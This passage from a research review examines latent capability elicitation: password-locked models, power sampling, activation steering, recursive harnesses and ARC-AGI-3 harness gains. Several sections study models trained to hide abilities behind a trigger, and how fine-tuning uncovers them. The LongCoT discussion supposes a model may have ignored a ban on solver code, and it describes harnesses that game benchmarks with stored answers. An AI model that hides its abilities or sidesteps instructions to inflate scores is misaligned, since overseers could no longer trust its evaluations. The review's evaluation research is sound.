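Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program checked the model's answers but the model had no correct solutions to copy. In one version, the model wrote 640 attempts, trained on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability to program and to find mistakes in code. It worked much less well for mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at the subject, because the locked model rarely wrote a correct attempt that training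 could reinforce. The mathematical ability was still in the weights, so a failed reinforcement learning run doesn't prove that an ability is absent.

We can learn less about prompting from these experiments. On MMLU, worked examples in the prompt sometimes did not recover the hidden performance. But Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor test of prompting methods, because they made no special effort to prevent clever prompts from unlocking the models.

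Hofstätter and colleagues compared the methods more directly in *The Elicitation Game*. They tested ordinary password-locked models and models with a tougher lock, which disrupts the model's internal activations when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability with both kinds of lock, while steering the activations did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning unlocked the models with the tougher lock, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have underestimated their programming ability.

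### Sampling whole answers by their probability

Ordinary base models may also hold abilities that the usual way of sampling misses. If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely answers more likely, a different sampler might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling each response y with a probability of

p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

where p(y) is the probability that the base model gives to the whole response, and the sum runs over all possible responses. They set α to 4, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

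This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token without regard to what comes after it. Suppose a solution can begin with step A, which leads to one complete response with probability 0.4, or step B, which leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling picks A 40% of the time. A low temperature weights the steps by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it picks A only 16% of the time. Power sampling, as Karan and Du call their method, weights the complete responses instead, which gives 0.4⁴ for A and 3 × 0.2⁴ for B, so it picks A 84% of the time. It favours a first step that leads to one very probable response over a step that leads to many less probable ones.

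Nobody can compute the sum over all responses, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program extends a response by up to 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, favoring the one the base model makes more probable. After ten rewrites, it extends the response again. They estimate this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

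The table compares accuracy on MATH-500 with that of the same models after training with GRPO.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO | Share of gap closed by power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% | 86% |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of baseline. Lowering the temperature, a standard setting that requires no extra compute, closed 67% of it for the first model and 54% for the second. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, power sampling closed 92% and 53% of the gap.

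Karan and Du also report that power sampling beat GRPO at programming, but the GRPO training used only mathematics, and their baseline is doubtful. They measured 32.9% for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sampling on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.0% for the same baseline, which is higher than the 62.2% Karan and Du got with power sampling.

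On mathematics, Azizi and colleagues confirmed the result with a faster sampler, which writes 64 responses in parallel and regularly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the better ones. It scored 76.1% and 71.5% on MATH-500 for the two models, within three points of GRPO, and took about one and a half times as long as ordinary sampling. They took the GRPO models from Karan and Du, so only their sampling results are an independent check.

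Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation for these gains. They argue that neither sampler comes close to its target distribution, and that both mainly select high-probability text. To test this, they ran 16 low-temperature attempts at each problem and, after every 64 tokens, kept copies of only the four most probable. With Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0% on MATH-500, close to the 70.6% they measured for Power-SMC. When they trained the same model to match the power distribution more closely, its answers became too short to be useful, because short responses tend to have higher probabilities.

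Talwar and colleagues report only diagnostics, not benchmark scores, for Karan and Du's own sampler. Their criticism also does not refute the main finding. In their tests, ordinary sampling scored 39.0%, so even the simple selection rule added 31 points without changing the weights or checking any answer.

A more serious doubt is whether the gains on MATH-500 reflect reasoning. As discussed earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of these problems word for word, and a sampler that favours probable text would also favour memorised solutions. Memorisation by Qwen can't be the whole explanation, because in Karan and Du's tests the score of Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, also rose, from 40.0% to 50.8%. But GRPO hardly improved Phi-3.5-mini, so there is no meaningful GRPO gain to compare with the sampler's.

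### Steering the base model's activations

Another way to draw reasoning out of a base model is to change its activations as it writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* to find out what reasoning models learn in training. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, based on patterns in its activations. One category might be checking a result, and another setting a subgoal. For each category, they then found a vector they could add to the base model's activations to make it continue more as the trained model would.

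In the test, the base model generates the answer while the trained model processes the same text. When both predict the same next token, the program does not change the base model's activations. When they differ, the program uses the trained model's activations to choose a category, then adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. A small network sets the vector's strength. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the program steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens.

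| Trained model | Training | Base model on MATH-500 | Steered base model | Trained model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
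| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Steering closed an average of 76% of the gap across three mathematics benchmarks for the four models trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 8% for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation can extend a base model's coverage. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the result for the distilled models may instead reflect their method's failure to find good vectors for them.

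The directions of the vectors mattered. In two of the pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap, while random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Steering with randomly chosen categories closed only 20% to 28% of the gap.

The steered model still depends on the trained one, which determines where to steer and with which vector. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions can't carry enough information to reveal the answers, but arithmetic alone doesn't support this. With 15 categories, each steered token can carry up to 3.9 bits, so 50 of them could carry 195 bits, while a whole number below 1,000 takes only ten. A vector for checking a result seems unlikely to convey digits, but it could convey that a result needs checking, which is often the hard part. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can carry out the steps when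 something else decides on them, but not that it could solve the problems alone.

Some of the gap may also come from a poor baseline. The 32-billion-weight base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-weight one on all three benchmarks, which suggests that the prompt lowered its scores. A better prompt might have closed part of the gap without any steering.

### From planted abilities to natural ones

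A password-locked model may fail for a different reason than a model that fails naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the tasks well and then taught them a simple rule for when to do so, so the ability is easy to bring out. An ability learned in ordinary training may depend on context in more complicated ways, and a model may be less likely to use it. The locked models had also learned to imitate answers from a weak model that was itself imitating a strong one, which gave reinforcement learning a better start than it might have in practice.

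The researchers tested one of these doubts with small transformers that learned to apply sequences of invented functions. Some learned the functions first and the lock afterwards, while others had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data, though still a small amount. This suggests that quick recovery depends partly on how the researchers hid the ability.

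Unlearning, which is training meant to remove an ability, is a more natural test because the ability usually comes from ordinary pretraining. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes earlier work in which a few steps of fine-tuning brought the unwanted behaviour back. But developers suppressed these abilities deliberately, so we can learn little from these cases about abilities that nobody tried to hide.

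*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models' scores on reasoning tests depended heavily on the worked examples in the prompt. Longer examples generally raised the score on MATH-500, but on harder problems they could limit how long a model reasoned, so those problems were tested without examples. The best prompt on one benchmark can therefore hide ability on another, even when no one has trained the model to hide it.

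*Structured but Silent* (2026) compared two ways of using Llama 3.1 8B to classify questions by the capabilities needed to answer them. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, got all three parts of the classification right for 94.0% of the questions. The model itself did so for only 68.0% when it had to write the answer after seeing four examples. Some of this difference may come from the probe's training, which taught it how the researchers applied the categories. The result is good evidence that the model's activations contain the relevant information, but weaker evidence that the model can use it.

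Experiments with planted abilities prove that a model can have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out, and the natural cases make it likely that this also happens when nobody intends it. But the experiments can't show how often it happens, or that one or two examples would bring out a natural ability. If light fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, that is better evidence that the model lacks it than a failed prompt is, but it isn't proof.

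### What the text ceiling leaves out

A password is text, so hiding an ability behind one doesn't lower the text ceiling, max_φ J(θ, φ). It lowers only the score people reach without the password. These experiments therefore can't show whether the text ceiling is below what the weights hold.

Sampling and steering are more relevant to that question because a prompt cannot set either one directly. A developer who can see token probabilities can add a sampler to the harness, which makes it part of the text layer, but steering vectors act inside the model. If no prompt can reproduce what these methods achieve, prompts alone have a lower ceiling than the whole text layer, and the text layer has a lower ceiling than the weights. This is plausible, but no experiment on a large language model has proved it, because a prompt that nobody has tested might match the steered model.

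Tuned input vectors give some idea of how hard an ability is to bring out. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) counts how many vectors a model needs before its performance stops improving. Repeating a single token took few, while chess kept improving with hundreds. Tuned vectors also partly reversed the effects of an earlier fine-tuning. But the coin networks showed that tuned vectors can supply much of an ability themselves, which is a weakness of this measure.

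The hidden-ability experiments also show that a gain from training can come from an ability the model already had. Someone who tested the locked programming model only with ordinary prompts, before and after reinforcement learning, would have seen a weak programmer become a strong one. Even if they had compared results over many attempts, they might have counted the newly solved problems as new abilities. But the model could already solve those problems before training when the prompt included the password.

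Fine-tuning can raise a model's score even when the training data contain no better answers than its own. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's answers slightly improved two of the four kinds of locked model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own power-sampled responses improved its MATH-500 performance more than reinforcement learning that rewarded responses to which it already assigned high probability. Neither method used information about which answers were correct, so easier access to existing abilities explains the gains better than new abilities do.

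Learning speed can help show whether training unlocked an existing ability or taught a new one, since *Bits That Count* found that unlocking takes far less information. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* uses learning speed this way to audit models, and finds that the audit's reliability depends heavily on the fraction of weights trained. Slow learning is harder to interpret, because the locked models needed hundreds of examples on MMLU even though the researchers knew the ability was there.

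## How much do deployed systems gain when only the text and code around the model change?

Unlike researchers who lock an ability behind a password, developers of a deployed system don't know whether its weights hold a given ability. They can, however, keep the model fixed, rewrite the text and code around it, and measure how much the score rises. That gain is a lower bound on headroom, which Lee regards as the practical question. In recent experiments the gain ranges from about one percentage point to almost a hundred, though in some of the largest cases the new code or hints may have done part of the task for the model.

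### The "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis

Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) argue in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* that frontier models are "severely underutilized" because the systems around them organise calls badly, where a call is one run of the model on one input. A model can do very well on olympiad problems and still fail at a long task made of easy steps, and they suspect that the fault lies in how people use the model.

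Models do worse on inputs unlike their training data, such as very long ones. They argue that a system can avoid these inputs by splitting a task into parts that each resemble something the model has trained on. Deciding how to split the task must also be a familiar kind of problem, or the model will fail at that instead. If both conditions hold, the system can solve tasks that no single call to the model could.

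The hypothesis also covers training. Zhang, Li and Khattab expect the next big advance to come from training models to divide up work, rather than from further scaling. In one of their examples, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved almost none of the problems in a test with eight target items in a million tokens. After RL on a version with one item in 32,000 tokens, it solved all of them. Zhang (2026) had already predicted, in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, that the language models of the near future will be what people now call scaffolds, or harnesses.

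### Recursive language models

The Qwen3 model in that example ran inside a recursive language model, a harness that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) introduced in *Recursive Language Models*. The harness stores the user's input as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it into the model's context. The model at first sees little more than the length of the input and a short extract. The system then repeats these steps:

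1. The model writes code that examines the input, for example by searching for a keyword or cutting the text into pieces.
2. The harness runs the code, which can call a model on any piece and store the answer in another variable.
3. The harness shows the model a shortened version of whatever the code printed.
4. If the code has set a variable for the final answer, the harness returns it. Otherwise the model writes more code.

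Because the calls happen inside code, a short loop can make a separate call for each of a thousand documents. An ordinary agent has to write out each request, so it can delegate only a few. The final answer can also be longer than anything the model could write in a single response.

The table shows results for GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling the sub-calls. At a recursion depth of 1, sub-calls are ordinary calls. At greater depths, a sub-call can have its own programming environment and make further calls. The last column shows results for OpenCode, a coding agent that received the input as a file.

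| Task | Input (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | Code, no sub-calls | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| CodeQA (questions about software) | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| OOLONG (counting kinds of question) | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (listing pairs of users) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 4.8 |

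GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the input did not fit in its 272,000-token context window. Any harness that keeps the documents outside the window avoids this problem, and OpenCode did slightly better than recursion.

OOLONG-Pairs is more informative because the input fits in the context window. The model must classify many short questions and then list every pair of users whose questions meet a condition. In one of the paper's example runs, the answer contained 10,731 pairs. Code can easily produce such a list once the model has classified the questions, so GPT-5's score of 0.1 does not mean it cannot classify them. The sub-calls also helped, since code without them scored 32 points lower than recursion at depth 3.

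The harness can't make up for a model's weak programming. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, improved its OOLONG score from 36.0 to 48.0 at depth 1 but fell to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors, which do more damage when every sub-call also writes code. They also had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's prompt because the model was making thousands of calls for simple tasks. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduced the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant calls, long delays and badly formatted answers.

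### The LongCoT-mini case

In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab tested the hypothesis on LongCoT, a benchmark of problems built from smaller ones that depend on each other. Models can solve the smaller problems in isolation but often fail the full problem. LongCoT-mini is an easier version with 500 problems in five subjects. GPT-5.2 scored highest in the benchmark's paper, with 38.7%. Zhang and Khattab ran it inside the recursive harness, with and without a page of tips.

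| System | Total | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7% | 26.0% | 37.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with tips | 28.6% | 37.0% | 27.0% | 32.0% | 19.1% | 30.0% |
| Recursive | 50.6% | 5.6% | 50.0% | 11.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
| Recursive, with tips | 65.6% | 32.0% | 52.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Without tips, the recursive system gained 12 points overall but did much worse at mathematics and computer science. Zhang and Khattab found from its logs that it usually tried to solve these problems by brute force in code, which crashed the programming environment or ran out of time. It also rarely checked the answers from sub-calls.

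They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the logs overnight and write tips. According to the tips, the model should use one call to get a plan that lists the parts of the problem and which parts depend on others. It should then send each part to a separate call, check the answer, store it and pass it on to the parts that need it. It must not solve any part with its own code.

Checking helps because errors compound when a problem has many parts. In a problem with 20 parts, raising the success rate per part from 95% to 99.5% raises the rate for the whole problem from 36% to 90%. Writing out steps gives a model more computation, but one long chain of reasoning has no separate place to store and check each result.

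Some of the gain may have come from code that solves the problems directly. The benchmark's creators had already pointed out that such solvers inflate scores in logic and chess. If each subject counts equally, these two account for about 80% of the final gain over GPT-5.2 alone. On the other three subjects, GPT-5.2 averaged 34.5% alone, 22.2% in the recursive harness, and 43.3% with the harness and tips. Solvers are a less likely explanation for this gain of about nine points over GPT-5.2 alone.

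The logic and chess scores rose to 99% with tips that banned solver code, which suggests that sub-calls can solve these problems too. But the model may have ignored the ban. Zhang and Khattab published the logs, so anyone could count how many successful runs used a solver.

The tips about the task also matter. Claude Code wrote them after reading attempts at LongCoT-mini, and Zhang and Khattab then scored the system on LongCoT-mini again. The tips give general instructions rather than answers, but they fit the benchmark closely and cover problems with circular dependencies. The 50.6% score without tips is therefore a better basis for estimating what the harness adds on an unfamiliar task.

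Tips alone don't explain the gain. Similar tips lowered the plain model's total by ten points, even though Zhang and Khattab say they revised those tips more often than the recursive system's. In mathematics, however, the plain model with tips scored 37.0%, five points above the recursive system with tips. The best mathematics result came from a prompt without code or sub-calls.

### Searching over harness code

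Claude Code's overnight work was a single round of revision, and *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates many. GEPA revises prompts, whereas Meta-Harness can rewrite the whole program that controls what a frozen model stores, retrieves and reads. Yoonho Lee is again the first author and Khattab is a co-author, so the experiments are not independent of the two arguments for headroom.

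The method keeps a folder with the code, scores and complete logs of every harness it has tried. In each round, Claude Code searches the folder, works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes new ones. The system tests them and adds the results to the folder. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

On a text classification task, the median harness scored 50.0% when Claude Code could read the complete logs, 34.6% when it saw only code and scores, and 34.9% when it saw code, scores and written summaries. The molecule search in *Feedback Descent* also depended on detailed feedback.

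Lee and colleagues tested the method in three areas. In text classification, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b assigned categories to legal cases, medical symptoms and chemical reactions after reading labelled examples. The chosen harness averaged 48.6% on test data, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the playbook method described earlier. It also used less than a quarter as much context as ACE. Most of the gain came from the legal cases. On nine datasets not used in the search, the harness beat ACE by 2.9 points.

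In mathematics, the automatically found harness looked up similar problems in a collection of at least 500,000 solved ones. It raised the average score of five models on 200 olympiad-level problems by 4.7 points, only 1.3 points more than the 3.4-point gain from a standard keyword search.

The third test was TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out on the command line. The table compares the new harnesses with some human-written ones.

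| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 27.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 28.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 37.6% |

With Opus 4.6, the new harness beat Terminus-KIRA by less than two tasks, and a score of 81.8% has been reported for another system, ForgeCode. But the new harness scored 18 points higher than Claude Code, which is a large gain for anyone switching from it. The choice of model mattered even more, since Opus 4.6 in its weakest harness scored 20 points higher than Haiku 4.5 in its best.

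### ARC-AGI-3

The largest measured gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple grid-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Each completed level earns a score of

min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the AI system takes. Because of the square, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns only 25%. A harness that helps a model remember what it has tried can therefore raise the score a lot by saving a moderate number of actions.

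In an early comparison reported in *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

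The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the game's grids and play well with a suitable strategy. The Foundation concludes from the contrast that handmade harnesses are a poor measure of general progress, because they work on games their builders know and fail on others. But the paper doesn't list TR87 among its three target games, so the Duke harness seems to have worked on at least one unfamiliar game.

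The more recent results come from harnesses that contain no strategy for the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's new model on private games with two harnesses. The standard harness passes on only the notes that the model writes for itself. The provider's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations.

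| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 36 points at every setting. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,000 with the provider's context management and $26,000 without it.

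OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when retained reasoning and compaction were turned on. OpenAI says the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long.

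OpenAI benefits when its models score higher, but ARC Prize ran the Astra comparison itself. These settings contain no information about the games, so the gains are good evidence of ability that the standard harness did not bring out. OpenAI trains its models with these settings and already uses them in its own products, so the gains don't mean that ChatGPT users can expect a similar improvement. The gap measures how much performance outside developers lose if they connect the same model to a generic harness.

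Some published comparisons mix the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The company's harness keeps a complete log of the game and lets the model write programs to search it. The company tested 25 games, the number in the public set, while official scores come from harder private games, so the 70-point difference combines the effects of the harness and the easier games.

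### When the harness does the work

The Strands harness follows *PRO-LONG* (2026), which records every observation, action and outcome in a log that the model searches with code. ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict how patrols would move. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

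A user who only wants the task done has no reason to care who supplied the solution, but it matters for judging what the weights can do. Astra wrote its own maze solver, so the ability to write it was in the weights. If a person writes the solver and puts it into the harness, a high score may show little more than that the model can run a program.

In the extreme case, a harness contains the answers. The ARC Prize Foundation released one that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. This is overfitting in the text layer, which means that the text or code works on the tasks used to develop it but fails on others. A harness can also overfit without storing answers, for example if its strategies suit only one kind of game.

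Meta-Harness ran this risk on TerminalBench-2, where it searched and reported scores on the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues defend this as standard practice on a small benchmark that many teams optimise for. They also read the resulting code and searched it for task-specific text. Code is easier to inspect than weights, and these checks can catch a stored answer, but they can't catch a rule that looks general and happens to suit these 89 tasks.

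Selecting the best of many harnesses also favours those that scored well by luck. In text classification, the highest score on the search data was 56.7%, eight points above the selected harness's test score, although the two sets may differ in difficulty. *WHALE* (2026), which combines Meta-Harness with training the model's weights, compares harnesses by trying each one once per example, so luck can affect its choices too.

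ARC Prize's account of its first milestone prize gives another reason for caution. It reports that one winner found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict the private ranking, and that the winning entry's best run had all its extra components switched off.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

Even with these precautions, a defender of the "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis can explain away any failure by saying that a better harness exists. Opus 4.6 scored zero on BP35 with and without the Duke harness, but another harness might have worked. The ceiling argument has the same weakness in its "some input" sense.

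To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to fix the model, a general harness and a budget before choosing the tasks. The tasks should consist of parts that the model can already solve separately. If a task has ten parts and the model solves each one 98% of the time, a system that manages the parts well should solve the whole task about 82% of the time. If the system solves it only 20% of the time, even when researchers give it the correct division into parts, something other than bad management is limiting it.

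If the system succeeds with that division but can't find one itself, the weights lack a skill that the hypothesis assumes they have. The test should also include the plain model with the same total computation budget, used for repeated attempts and a vote on the answer. Otherwise a gain from extra computation could be mistaken for a gain from better organisation.

The prediction about scaling needs a different test, which compares a new model in an old harness with an old model in a new harness. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this comparison. Under the standard harness, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The provider's context management then added at most 37 more points. The new weights therefore contributed more than the new harness, which counts against the idea that better management matters more than better models.

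The evidence is not conclusive, because Astra may be better at managing its own work. ARC Prize found that its notes were unusually precise and used a compact notation for each game's rules and the next moves. If Astra learned to write such notes in training, its higher score under the standard harness would partly support the hypothesis. Practice on similar games could also explain some of the improvement.

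### Does headroom shrink as models improve?

The ARC Prize Foundation expects the most general harness ideas to be built into the products that developers call "models". Its example is chain-of-thought reasoning, which, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, began as an outside harness around GPT-3, became an internal OpenAI project and was released as the model o1. Once a model reasons this way by default, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning adds less.

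That leaves less room for one method to help, but newer models may gain more from others. On TerminalBench-2, replacing Terminus 2 with Terminus-KIRA added 11.8 points for Opus 4.6 and 5.4 for the weaker Haiku 4.5. On ARC-AGI-3, retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 for Astra at maximum effort, though the two models were tested on different sets of games. Recursive language models also need a model that programs well, and the small Qwen3-8B struggled with the harness.

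In the mathematics results for Meta-Harness, however, the smaller model gained more. Retrieved solutions added 8.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano but only 1.6 for the larger GPT-5.4-mini. Perhaps the retrieved solutions supplied methods the smaller model lacked, whereas a memory or a programming environment helps only a model with the skill to use it. With so few models, the difference could also have other causes.

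Training can also increase what a harness adds. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a stronger model working inside the recursive harness. The fine-tuned model's scores in that harness rose by a median of 28% on four unrelated tasks, and it worked more than three times as fast. The training put the skill of using the harness into the weights, but the model still needed the harness to apply it.

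Astra already scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider's context management, so the benchmark can measure almost no further improvement. That score is weak evidence about how much headroom remains on harder tasks. To find out whether headroom is shrinking in general, researchers would need to run the same harnesses on several generations of models, using tasks that even the newest model often fails.
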